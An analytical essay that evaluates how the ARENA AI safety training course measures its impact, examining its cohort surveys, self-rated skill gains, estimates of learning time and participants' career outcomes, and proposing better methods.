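# How Joly Scriven and ARENA evaluate an AI safety training programme

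## ARENA's course, its impact reports and its surveys

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London for people who want to do technical work on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, a branch of that field, means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. About 30 people take the course at a time. They work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where safety organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact also have desks. ARENA numbers its runs 4.0, 5.0 and so on, and the participants in each run make up a cohort.

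ARENA's staff publish an impact report on each cohort, in which they judge the run against four success criteria. Joly Scriven, the Operations Lead, co-wrote the report on ARENA 5.0 and produced those on 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0. Across those four cohorts, 110 participants answered nearly the same questions within fourteen months, so the reports are a good case for studying how far a small training programme can measure its own effect.

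### The curriculum and the participants

The first week is optional. It covers neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, and PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build them. ARENA encourages everyone to attend, but two to six people in each of the last four cohorts skipped it because they already knew the material.

The next week covers transformers and mechanistic interpretability. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internals produce its output. Participants build a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and then reproduce results from well-known papers. One of these papers traces how a small model picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people.

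The third week is on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Participants program agents with two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then move on to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. The fourth week covers evaluations, or evals, which test a language model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and its tendencies. Participants decide which threats to test for, write multiple-choice questions with a model's help, and build language-model agents, which can take actions with software tools.

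In the final week, every participant does a small research project called the capstone. Since ARENA 5.0, the week has also included careers talks and one-to-one conversations with former participants who now work in the field. Participants therefore take the closing survey after several days of thinking about jobs in AI safety, which may affect how they rate their confidence in that career.

The outline stayed the same from 5.0 to 7.0, but the content changed a good deal for 8.0. ARENA describes five of the new exercise sets as separate days in a chapter on alignment science, which covers topics such as why a model misbehaves and how to interpret models that reason at length. The interpretability and evals weeks also gained new topics. The evals week now includes AI control, which means safeguards meant to work even if the model is untrustworthy. Ratings of the interpretability week in 8.0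 therefore cover somewhat different material from the ratings by earlier cohorts.

Days usually begin with a lecture, after which participants work through exercises in pairs while teaching assistants answer questions. In the call for applicants to its ninth run, ARENA (2026) asks for good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. It covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and then have an interview. According to the report on 7.0, ARENA selects mainly on how likely applicants are to go into AI safety rather than general AI development, and on their technical aptitude, especially in programming. It advertises in fairly narrow channels, such as the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, to reach people who already know something about the field.

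Scriven says explicitly that the course is not truly entry-level. Of the 26 people who completed 8.0, eight came from AI safety jobs, fellowships or independent research, another eight were doctoral students, and only one was a working software engineer. The 7.0 cohort had seven software engineers out of 29. Many participants have therefore chosen the field, or nearly chosen it, before they arrive.

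### Who writes the reports

The people who run ARENA's course also write its impact reports. Scriven wrote the report on 5.0 with James Hindmarch, the Programme Lead. James Fox, who advised the programme, reviewed it. Scriven wrote the report on 6.0 alone, and Hindmarch and Fox commented on it. Hindmarch was the only named reviewer of the reports on 7.0 and 8.0.

That list includes no outside evaluator. Scriven runs the logistics, and one survey question asks whether ARENA was well run logistically. Hindmarch leads the programme, wrote some of the new teaching material for 8.0, and then reviewed the account of how participants received it. One small team chooses the questions, collects the answers and decides which of them to stress. None of this suggests that anyone skewed the figures, and Scriven reports complaints at some length. Those in the 8.0 report include rushed lectures, a crowded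 office, and a residence 40 minutes away that had no air conditioning during a heatwave. Scriven does not state whether participants answer the main surveys anonymously, which would affect how freely they criticise people they have worked beside for five weeks.

ARENA's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its grant pages, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) and Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), both give the purpose as equipping talented people to contribute directly to alignment in technical roles. Scriven seems to have written partly for the funder, since the report on ARENA 7.0 calls that run "arguably the most successful of our 2025 grant period".

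### Four criteria and the evidence for each

ARENA aims to source high-quality participants, upskill them in machine learning for AI safety, integrate them with people already in the field, and accelerate their move into AI safety careers. The kind of evidence varies a good deal between these four aims.

For sourcing, Scriven cites the number of applications, the participants' degrees and jobs, and their ratings of their own skills before the course. These ratings are hard to interpret because they are also the baseline for measuring what people learnt, so Scriven can read high ratings as a strong intake and low ones as room to grow. Scriven took higher starting ratings in reinforcement learning and evals in ARENA 7.0 as a sign of a particularly able cohort. The starting ratings were lower in 8.0, which Scriven attributed to doctoral researchers from other fields who were especially aware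 of how much they had to learn. Either explanation may well be right, but the ratings are weak evidence of who came if any result can be read favourably. Scores from the coding test would be better evidence, but ARENA does not publish them.

The evidence is most complete for upskilling. Participants rate their skills before and after the course, judge whether they met their own goals, and estimate how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone.

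The evidence for integration is mainly one rating of how valuable it was to be based at LISA, and selected quotations about lunches, talks and new acquaintances. This evidence shows that people liked the place and met others there, but it includes no count of collaborations, introductions or lasting contacts, which are what integration would mean a year later.

For the careers criterion, participants rate how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them, both before and after the course. On the last day, they also rate whether ARENA has put them in a stronger position to contribute to the field, and report whether they have a job offer, are in a hiring process, are applying, or plan to apply. Careers is the only one of the four criteria for which ARENA reports an outcome outside the course, which is participants' job-search status on the last day.

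### The surveys in order

The procedure has hardly changed since ARENA 5.0. Participants fill in the first survey before day one. They rate themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) in fields such as reinforcement learning and on specific tasks such as building a DQN agent. The survey also includes the question about whether AI safety is the right field. For questions that present a statement, participants rate their agreement from 1 (total disagreement) to 10 (total agreement).

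At the end of each day, participants open a short form with a QR code and spend about two minutes filling it in. It asks how the day's pair programming went and has space for worries and requests. ARENA feeds the pair programming answers into an algorithm that matches people with partners they work well with. The form is mostly used to adjust the course while it is running, and very little of what it collects reaches the published reports. That seems a missed opportunity, since participants give these answers during the work, before feelings about leaving might affect them.

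On the last day comes the second survey. It covers the same skills as the first and adds questions that only make sense at the end:

- how much participants enjoyed the course and the exercises, and how good the teaching was;
- whether they achieved their goals;
- how many weeks each part would have taken them to learn alone;
- whether the course was too short, too long or "just right";
- which part they liked best, and what they stand to do next.

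Some questions are multiple choice and others are open, including one about the most valuable thing a participant gained. Staff sort the written answers into themes and count them.

Scriven added a question in 7.0 and kept it in 8.0. It asks participants how accurately, in hindsight, they assessed their own knowledge in the first survey. Scriven presents it as an attempt to account for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate their ability.

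The report on 8.0 says that one of the 27 participants left partway through, and its survey results cover the 26 who finished. Scriven notes in the report on 7.0 that the figures for the optional first week include people who skipped it, so the gain in "neural network fundamentals" partly reflects people who never attended those classes. Neither detail makes a large difference in cohorts like these, though with fewer than 30 people, one missing answer from an unhappy participant could move an average a little.

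### What changed from ARENA 2.0 and 4.0

ARENA advertised its second run, which began in May 2023, as a six-week bootcamp to prepare people for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety. In their report on it, O'Rourke and McDougall assessed the programme against three goals. Two of them, technical upskilling and career acceleration, are still among ARENA's criteria. The third was to improve participants' "inside views", meaning their own reasoned opinions about the various approaches to alignment. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that this was hard to measure because there was no correct belief to test for. By 4.0 the goal was no longer listed.

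O'Rourke and McDougall drew their evidence from an exit survey and the capstone projects. In the survey, 14 people strongly agreed and two agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. The projects provided evidence that didn't depend on self-ratings, since somebody who can investigate how a maze-solving network came to pursue the wrong goal has shown some skill. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to judge future projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and replicability, and code quality. They also planned to contact participants after about six months to ask whether ARENA had helped them get hired. None of Scriven's reports includes project scores of that kind or results from a six-month follow-up, so the 2023 plan was more ambitious in these two respects than what ARENA now publishes.

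The report on ARENA 4.0, which ran in September and October 2024, already used the four criteria. The integration criterion then had a second part, to "legitimise AI safety as a compelling field to work in", which later versions dropped. Chloe Li, who led that run, analysed the data and wrote the report with Hindmarch, and Fox reviewed and edited it. ARENA surveyed the 33 participants on the first and last days, but says it drew mainly on the answers from the last day. In that final survey, participants rated their confidence on specific tasks out of 7, and the average for the interpretability tasks was 5.64.

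The 5.64 rating is hard to interpret because ARENA didn't ask participants to rate their skills on the first day. Nobody can tell how much of it reflects skills they already had, and ten people in the cohort had more than four years' experience as software engineers. ARENA did ask about confidence in AI safety as a career at the start and end of the course, so it could report a change in confidence but not in skills.

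From 5.0 on, the two surveys cover the same domains by design, and each skill rating out of 10 has a counterpart from before the course. This was the main advance in method, and it made possible every before-and-after figure that Scriven has published since. The earlier scores, out of 7 for a handful of tasks, cannot be converted into gains on a ten-point scale, so any comparison of skill gains between cohorts has to start with 5.0.

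### The four cohorts

Applications roughly doubled between 6.0 and 8.0, while the number of places stayed the same. ARENA selected 31 of about 280 applicants (11%) for 6.0 and 35 of about 570 (6%) for 8.0. Some of its counts are slightly inconsistent. ARENA put applications for 5.0 at about 350 in the 5.0 report and about 330 in the 7.0 report. The summary of the 8.0 report mentions 30 offers, but according to the main text, ARENA selected 35 people and eight could not come, which matches the 27 who started.

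| Cohort | Dates | Applications (approx.) | Participants in the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 350 | 28 |
| 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | 280 | 27 |
| 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | 370 | 29 |
| 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 570 | 26 |

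## Measuring skill with self-ratings before and after the course

ARENA's evidence that people learn on the course comes almost entirely from ratings they give themselves. Scriven publishes the average rating for each skill before and after the course, and the gain is the difference between the two.

### Rating a field and rating a task

Some questions ask participants to rate their skill in a whole field, such as reinforcement learning. In its report on 5.0, ARENA called most of these ratings "domain knowledge". From 6.0 on, Scriven called them "domain confidence", which is more accurate because nobody tested what participants knew.

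| Field | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.82 → 8.35 (+1.5) | 6.8 → 8.0 (+1.2) | 6.2 → 8.7 (+2.5) | 5.7 → 8.0 (+2.3) |
| PyTorch | 5.04 → 7.43 (+2.4) | 5.1 → 7.1 (+2.0) | 4.9 → 7.4 (+2.5) | 4.3 → 7.0 (+2.7) |
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 (+2.7) | 3.7 → 6.1 (+2.4) | 3.7 → 7.0 (+3.3) | 3.7 → 6.4 (+2.7) |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 6.4 (+3.2) | 3.2 → 5.8 (+2.6) | 4.0 → 7.0 (+3.0) | 3.0 → 6.0 (+3.0) |
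| Evals | 3.9 → 7.5 (+3.6) | 4.2 → 7.0 (+2.8) | 4.5 → 7.9 (+3.4) | 3.7 → 7.3 (+3.6) |

A few of these figures are uncertain because the reports are inconsistent. The summary and results of the 6.0 report give starting ratings of 3.7 for interpretability and 4.2 for evals, but the passage on selection gives 3.4 and 3.9. The lower numbers match the starting ratings from ARENA 5.0, so Scriven probably carried them over by mistake. The 8.0 report gives the final interpretability rating as 6.4 in the summary and 6.3 in the body. Neither discrepancy would change a gain by more than 0.3 points.

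Other questions name a specific task, and Scriven calls them "task-anchored" in the report on 8.0. Participants rate their confidence in identifying circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, and in building a DQN agent. A DQN agent is a program that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each possible action will bring in the long run, and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. A PPO agent instead adjusts its way of choosing actions directly, in small steps.

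| Task | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying circuits | 4.0 → 8.0 (+4.0) | 4.2 → 7.9 (+3.7) | 4.2 → 8.7 (+4.5) | 4.3 → 7.9 (+3.6) |
| Building a one-layer transformer | – | – | – | 6.6 → 9.2 (+2.6) |
| Understanding core reinforcement learning terms | 4.5 → 8.4 (+3.9) | 5.6 → 8.5 (+2.9) | 6.2 → 9.1 (+2.9) | 4.0 → 8.1 (+4.1) |
| Building a DQN agent | 4.0 → 8.2 (+4.2) | 4.2 → 7.6 (+3.4) | 6.1 → 9.3 (+3.2) | 3.3 → 7.9 (+4.6) |
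| Building a PPO agent | – | – | 5.5 → 9.0 (+3.5) | 2.9 → 7.6 (+4.7) |
| Implementing learning from human feedback | – | – | – | 4.6 → 8.5 (+3.9) |
| Designing evals | 4.2 → 9.0 (+4.8) | 5.2 → 8.7 (+3.5) | 6.4 → 9.3 (+2.9) | 5.0 → 8.1 (+3.1) |
| Building a language-model agent | – | – | – | 4.5 → 8.3 (+3.8) |

In 17 of these 21 cases, confidence in the task rose by more than confidence in the field it belongs to, probably because ARENA teaches these tasks. Participants build a DQN agent during the reinforcement learning week, so on the last day they are rating something they have recently done. Unlike a field, a task can also be finished, and participants can see whether their agent learns. After a week of interpretability, they can use several methods but have heard of many more, so "complete expert" may seem further away than it did in the first survey.

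The high task ratings are hard to interpret, though, because participants worked through pre-written exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Someone who chooses 8 for building a DQN agent may mean that they could build another from a blank file, or only that they could follow the exercise again. ARENA doesn't publish ratings from months later, when people will have forgotten some of the detail. In ARENA 8.0, some participants said that they and others had got through only about half of the interpretability material, but average confidence in identifying circuits still rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

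Scriven sometimes concluded more from these ratings than they can support. In the reports on ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, Scriven claimed that the interpretability week turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who could contribute to research. Scriven was right to drop the claim from the 8.0 report, because ARENA had not assessed whether participants could do such research.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

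On a scale that stops at 10, people who start high have little room to rise. Confidence in designing evals rose by 4.8 points in 5.0 but by only 2.9 in 7.0, so the later cohort seems to have learnt much less. But the 5.0 participants started at 4.2, with 5.8 points of room above them, while the 7.0 participants started at 6.4, with 3.6 points. A fairer comparison divides the gain by the room:

share of room gained = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (10 − first rating)

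This gives 4.8 ÷ 5.8 = 0.83 for the 5.0 cohort and 2.9 ÷ 3.6 = 0.81 for the 7.0 cohort. Both cohorts' ratings rose by about four-fifths of the maximum possible amount, so nearly all of the apparent difference between them disappears.

The same calculation gives 0.73 for ARENA 6.0 and 0.62 for ARENA 8.0. The ceiling therefore can't explain the small gain in ARENA 8.0, where participants' ratings started at 5.0 and finished lower than any other cohort's. Some complained that the evals exercises gave little immediate feedback, and wanted clearer guidance on what makes an eval strong. These problems may partly explain the small gain, though chance can also produce differences between groups this small.

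The calculation changes how the cohorts rank on building a DQN agent. The 7.0 participants had the smallest gain, 3.2 points, but the largest share, 0.82. Those in 8.0 had the largest gain, 4.6 points, and a share of 0.69. The four exceptions among the task ratings also disappear, because every task rating rose by more than the rating for its field when measured by share.

The share treats a rise from 8 to 9 as equal to a rise from 4 to 7 because each covers half of the remaining room for improvement, but nothing in the surveys justifies this. A share calculated from cohort averages can also differ from the average of individual participants' shares, which only ARENA has the data to calculate.

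In ARENA 8.0, 16 of the 26 participants rated themselves 10 for building a one-layer transformer. In 7.0, the average rating for designing evals was 9.3, so at least 19 of the 29 participants must have chosen 9 or 10. No formula can recover what people would have answered on a longer scale, but harder tasks would spread the ratings out again. For example, ARENA could ask participants to rate their ability to repair a DQN agent that fails to learn, or to design an eval for a threat the course never covered.

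### When learning changes the standard

Some participants in 6.0 told ARENA that their ratings might not capture everything they had learnt. During the course they had discovered whole areas they had never explored, and weaknesses they hadn't known about when they filled in the first survey. If so, their first ratings were too high and the published gain is too small. Scriven called this a difficult issue to solve robustly and referred to the Dunning-Kruger effect in a footnote.

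Response shift is a more exact name for what these participants described. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, examined programmes that change the standard by which people judge themselves. The Dunning-Kruger effect could explain why a beginner's first rating is too high, but subtracting that rating from a later one is misleading because the person has used two different standards.

Howard warned that this problem can affect even true experiments. If ARENA chose its participants by lottery and also surveyed the applicants who lost, only the people who took the course would have changed the standard they use to rate themselves. Comparing the two groups' ratings would therefore still be misleading.

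To address this, Scriven asked participants in 7.0 and 8.0 how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0, ARENA found that roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most participants thought they had been broadly accurate, a "significant minority" said they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves.

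The 8.0 answers don't suggest that the course mainly showed people how little they had known, which was the worry that led to the question. If it had, many should have said that their first ratings were too high. The answers from people who now think their first ratings were too low imply that the gains in 8.0 are somewhat overstated. That fits Scriven's explanation of the cohort's low starting ratings.

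These answers suggest the direction of the error, but Scriven doesn't give the size of people's errors or the number in the minority. The average self-rating for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0. If eight of the 26 participants had first rated themselves 1.5 points too low and two had rated themselves 2 points too high, the corrected starting average would be about 3.3, and the gain would fall from 3.0 to 2.7. If the eight had been 3 points too low, the gain would be about 2.2. The question also covers all of a person's knowledge at once, so somebody who overrated their reinforcement learning and underrated their PyTorch would find it hard to answer.

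### Rating the starting point afterwards

A retrospective pretest would give a number. On the last day, participants would rate each skill as it is now and then, by the same standard, as it was before the course. Here is an invented example for reinforcement learning:

| Participant | First survey | Last day | Starting skill, as rated on the last day | Ordinary gain | Gain by one standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
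| Ana | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Ana had read about reinforcement learning and thought she understood it until she tried to build an agent. Ben had used much of the mathematics in his doctorate but didn't know it would carry over. Ben learnt far more than Ana on the ordinary measure, although she learnt more by a single standard. The average gains on the two measures differ by only half a point because Ana's and Ben's errors partly cancel. The same may have happened in 7.0.

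Howard recommended retrospective ratings and reviewed research in which they measured change better than ordinary first ratings did. *Measuring change in a short-term educational program using a retrospective pretest design* used four years of results to show that students consistently overestimated their starting knowledge. Some ARENA 6.0 participants believed they had done the same. University of Wisconsin Extension's *Retrospective Post-then-Pre* (2021) notes that both ratings are on one form, so an evaluator can pair them without knowing who filled it in. ARENA's participants might answer more frankly on an anonymous form.

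But the method brings new biases. Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* lists faulty memory and a desire to show that one has learnt something. At ARENA, people answer at the end of five weeks with staff they have come to know, and they could make the course look better by rating their starting skill lower. University of Wisconsin Extension notes that some researchers think memory can be biased even over short periods. *The inclusion of then-test questions in post-test questionnaires* (2012) also provides evidence that people rate their present state differently when the form includes questions about the past. Because of problems like these, *Revisiting the utility of retrospective pre-post designs* urges evaluators to test such a measure thoroughly before they use it widely.

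ARENA should therefore keep its first survey. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) describe a line of work in which evaluators collect starting ratings both before a course and retrospectively after it, then use the difference to look for bias, including bias from inexperience and from how people want to present themselves. ARENA could do the same by replacing its single question about accuracy with one retrospective rating per skill. Participants should rate their present skills first, on a page they can't go back to, so that thinking about the past doesn't change those ratings.

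### Self-ratings and tested knowledge

Even if ARENA corrected perfectly for response shift, it would still be measuring people's opinions of their own skill. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies of education and workplace training, found that self-assessed knowledge was only moderately related to what people had learnt. It was most strongly related to their motivation and satisfaction. Self-assessments matched learning more closely when people practised them and got feedback on their accuracy, but they were still more strongly related to motivation. The paper also found that nearly a third of evaluation studies treated self-assessed knowledge as evidence of learning.

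ARENA's reports belong with that third. The finding matters most for 7.0, whose participants enjoyed the course more than any other cohort and finished with the highest or joint-highest average in every field. They may have enjoyed the course more because they learnt more, but they may also have rated their skills generously because they enjoyed it. Ratings collected on the last day can't separate these explanations.

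Other research has measured the correlation between self-ratings and tested ability, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* reports a correlation of 0.466 across 67 studies and more than 68,500 people. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* reports 0.33 for general mental ability, from 41 studies. Squaring these figures shows that self-ratings account for about a fifth of the differences in language performance and a tenth of those in mental ability. ARENA teaches neither subject, so the correlation for its participants could be higher or lower.

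Both analyses suggest easy ways to improve ARENA's self-ratings. In the language studies, accuracy depended partly on whether people had criteria to judge themselves by, and on what kind. People estimated their mental ability more accurately when they compared themselves with a clearly specified group. ARENA describes only the ends of its scale and doesn't say whom a "complete expert" is better than. It could describe 5 as "can do this with documentation and no other help", or ask people to compare themselves with a newly hired research engineer.

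These correlations have limited bearing on Scriven's results because they mainly measure whether the people who rate themselves highest also perform best, while Scriven reports averages for a whole cohort. If some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves by as much, the average can still be about right. Satisfaction and response shift are a bigger problem because they could push most of a cohort's ratings in the same direction. Even so, participants spent a week writing reinforcement learning programs, and their average confidence in building one rose from 3.3 to 7.9. The ratings are good evidence that they learnt something, but not a reliable measure of how much.

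### Coding tasks and marked projects

The obvious alternative to self-ratings is to watch people do the work. A small training study from Boise State University shows how this can fit around an ordinary class on writing cover letters. Before and after the class, learners rated their confidence, wrote a letter from information they were given, and took a test on how cover letters should look. Afterwards they also re-rated their earlier confidence. Confidence was significantly linked to knowledge of the rules, but more weakly to the ability to write a letter. ARENA mostly wants to teach the second kind of skill, making something that works.

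ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, which it describes as similar to those on Leetcode, a website of short programming puzzles. This tests general programming, so it can't show whether someone has learnt to build a DQN agent. A better test might take an hour on the first morning and another hour in the final week. Participants could fill in the missing lines of a DQN program, find an error planted in a PPO agent, and explain what is wrong with a badly designed eval. Half the cohort could start with one version of the test and half with another of equal length, then switch in the final week, so that a difference in difficulty would not look like learning.

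ARENA would have to decide whether to allow AI coding assistants in the test, and apply the same rule at both sittings. Participants in 8.0 often asked for teaching on agentic coding, in which an AI system does much of the programming, and not everyone agrees on which skills the course should build. Some people would score close to zero the first time, which would be discouraging, and an hour's test could cover only a fraction of the course. The test would still let Scriven check the self-ratings against performance. If people whose confidence rose from 3 to 8 also went from failing the DQN exercise to passing it, there would be more reason to trust the ratings from earlier cohorts.

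After ARENA's second run, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted a way to score the open-ended exercises in each part of the course, to measure learning "through methods other than self-reporting". They also wanted standard requirements for capstone write-ups, to go with their marking criteria. No impact report from 4.0 to 8.0 includes scores for the exercises or the capstone projects. In the report on 4.0, ARENA said the projects were impressive and linked to two of them. In the later reports, capstones appear mainly as something participants enjoyed or valued.

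Marking the final projects would take staff time but almost none from participants. Two researchers from outside ARENA could score each project separately, without knowing which cohort it came from, and ARENA could publish the scores along with how often the markers agreed. These scores would show how well participants work at the end of the course, but not how much they have improved, since ARENA has no earlier project to compare with the final one. The 8.0 cohort also took part in a short project event called a hackathon. If ARENA held one early in the course and had the same markers score both projects, it could measure improvement in research as well as in coding.

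## Estimating ARENA's effect on learning time and careers

Even an ideal skills test would show only how much participants improved in five weeks, and some of them would have learnt part of the material anyway. An evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the course, to find the course's effect. ARENA asks participants to make that estimate themselves for learning, and relies mostly on what they report on the last day for careers.

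### How long people would have needed alone

Participants estimate how many weeks they would have needed to learn each taught week's material equally well on their own. ARENA averages the answers for each week, then adds the four averages to get the total it publishes.

| Estimated weeks of study alone | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
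| Reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evals | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Participants' estimates should be compared with the four taught weeks, because they don't cover the capstone. Their estimates imply that they learnt 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast at ARENA as they would have alone. ARENA's report on 8.0 compares the 9.6 weeks with a five-week course, which slightly understates the time saved.

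The answers depend on what people imagine studying alone would be like. Someone who pictures working through ARENA's free exercises will probably give a shorter time than someone who pictures starting from research papers. For 4.0, ARENA asked participants how long learning alone would take with access to its materials, and gave them a list of times to choose from. Scriven doesn't say whether the later surveys also specified access to the materials, or whether a "week" means full-time study.

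The weekly figures have helped ARENA find weak material. Participants in 4.0 thought they could have learnt the evals content alone in 1.6 weeks, and ARENA concluded that it needed to challenge them more. After 5.0, ARENA again listed evals as something to improve, because participants felt most able to learn that section alone. In 8.0, evals had the largest self-rated gain of any field but the shortest estimated learning time, at 1.3 weeks, so the self-ratings alone wouldn't have shown the problem. Judged by estimated learning time, ARENA spotted the weakness early but hasn't yet fixed it, though better AI tools may also have made the material easier to learn alone.

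A low estimate can have other causes. The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks in ARENA 7.0 to 2.4 in ARENA 8.0, when some participants got through only about half of the material and so may have had less to catch up on.

A bigger problem is that the question assumes people would have studied the material without ARENA. One participant in 8.0 said that the main benefit of ARENA wasn't speed but that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another, in 5.0, had started the material at home and was losing momentum after a week. If these people would otherwise have given up, they learnt the material because of ARENA, and a saving of five or six weeks doesn't describe its effect on them. The estimate may be about right for somebody who had already set aside a summer to study. The published average combines both cases.

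After ARENA's second run, O'Rourke and McDougall asked a more relevant question, and most participants said they wouldn't have been able to learn the interpretability material without ARENA. Scriven could ask participants how likely they would have been to finish each part within a year without the programme, as well as how long it would have taken. ARENA may soon be able to check the answers, since its report on 7.0 described plans to add user accounts and progress trackers to its learning website. These could show how long independent learners take and how many stop. These learners may be less able or less committed than the people ARENA admits, but their actual times would still help test participants' guesses.

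### Jobs and applications on the last day

The career counts look stronger before one asks when people got their offers.

| Status on the last day | 5.0 (28 people) | 6.0 (27) | 7.0 (29) | 8.0 (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety position starting within four months | 8, most arranged before the course | 4, timing not given | none reported | 6, all arranged before the course |
| In a hiring process | not reported | at least 2, begun because of ARENA | 4, of which 1 because of ARENA | 6, of which 2 because of ARENA |
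| Applying | 13 | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 6 | 8 | 11 | 5 |

The groups overlap in 6.0, where ARENA also counted one person who had found a part-time role through the course. For 7.0, the main text gives 25 people applying or planning to apply, but the summary gives 24.

At least 11 of the 18 full-time positions therefore predate the course, and Scriven doesn't link any of the others to it. Scriven discloses the timing for 5.0 and 8.0, but still calls the 8.0 outcomes "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool" when the six people with positions were already in that pool. In the report on 5.0, Scriven and Hindmarch explain that people with offers mostly came because the material would help them do those jobs better. That is a good reason to admit them, but to find out whether the course helped, ARENA would have to ask them, and ideally their managers, some months later.

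Hiring processes that began because of ARENA are better evidence of an effect. Scriven called the two in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had a job yet. If they do get one, the size of the effect will depend on what they would have done otherwise. For example, someone who would have found a similar job three months later has gained only three months. Across 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0, participants credited ARENA with at least five hiring processes and one part-time role, out of 82 people. This is a small number, but it was counted on the last day of the programme, and few people can find a vacancy, apply and get an offer within five weeks.

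### Whether AI safety is the right field

Participants' average confidence that AI safety is the right field for them rose from 7.9 to 8.4 in ARENA 5.0, from 7.7 to 8.4 in 6.0, from 8.3 to 8.7 in 7.0 and from 7.4 to 8.7 in 8.0. Scriven interpreted the rise in 8.0 as a sign that ARENA helps people test their fit for the work, and added that a fall would be "an equally useful outcome".

Both views are reasonable. A person who finds out in five weeks that they dislike the work has avoided a serious mistake. But if a rise and a fall both count in ARENA's favour, no answer to this question can count against it. ARENA has already interpreted one result both ways. Two participants in 4.0 became less sure about the field, and in its report ARENA welcomed this as a sign that the material was hard enough to test people. In a reply to a reader below the report, it called the same two people "quite a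 low attrition rate".

The steady rise in the average confidence rating is also less reassuring than it looks. If the ratings were probabilities and participants started with well-judged ones, a fair test of fit would make some people more confident and others less, leaving the average about the same. Anyone who could expect good news overall should already have been more confident. Yet the average rose in every cohort from ARENA 4.0 to ARENA 8.0. Participants may arrive too unsure of themselves, which is plausible for people moving in from other fields, or five weeks among enthusiastic colleagues may make them more confident than the evidence justifies.

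ARENA could tell these apart by deciding in advance what would count as a bad result. One example would be finding, a year later, that the people whose confidence rose most were no more likely than the others to be working in the field and glad of it. Scriven could also publish how many people became more confident and how many became less. In ARENA 8.0, 18 of the 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly, but the report doesn't give the direction.

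### Selection and signalling

Suppose that 80% of a cohort works in AI safety a year after the course, but 75% would have done so anyway. ARENA would deserve little credit for that result. Most of it would be a selection effect, meaning that it came from who ARENA admitted rather than from what the course did for them. ARENA is especially prone to this because it chooses applicants partly for how likely they are to enter the field. That is a sensible admissions policy, but it makes a high share of alumni in safety jobs weak evidence that the course worked.

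*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that ARENA teaches skills the field isn't short of. It is by a former participant and teaching assistant who writes on the forum LessWrong as themanxloiner and now works at MATS, a programme in which new AI safety researchers work with experienced mentors. ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with right answers and ready-made tests, while researchers have to choose their own experiments and cope with not knowing whether an idea will work. The post proposes replacing the exercises with four research projects of one week each, and requiring entrants to know ARENA's existing material.

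The post also claimed that ARENA mainly works as a signal to other programmes. Many participants had done safety research before they came. At least four people had gone on to elite fellowships after ARBOx, a two-week course based on a compressed version of ARENA's curriculum, so ARENA's extra three weeks might add little.

Hindmarch replied that earlier research experience was weak evidence of signalling, and that the ARBOx results could equally mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. The author then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word. The author suspected that the four ARBOx graduates would have had a very good chance of getting their fellowships without ARBOx, since all these programmes choose similar people.

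That argument is about selection, which differs from signalling. If ARENA only selects people, they would have had the same careers without it. Signalling would mean that attending changes their careers because employers notice ARENA on a CV, but doesn't make them better researchers. One such signal is the LinkedIn certificate that ARENA has given participants since 5.0, which it hopes will help their careers.

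As evidence against pure selection, Hindmarch said ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants on the margin of admission and found that attending had an effect. He conceded that signalling could explain it. ARENA hasn't published this analysis, so readers don't know how many people it covered, which outcomes it used or how large the effect was. It is probably the most relevant evidence ARENA has about careers, and ARENA could summarise the results without revealing how it chooses people.

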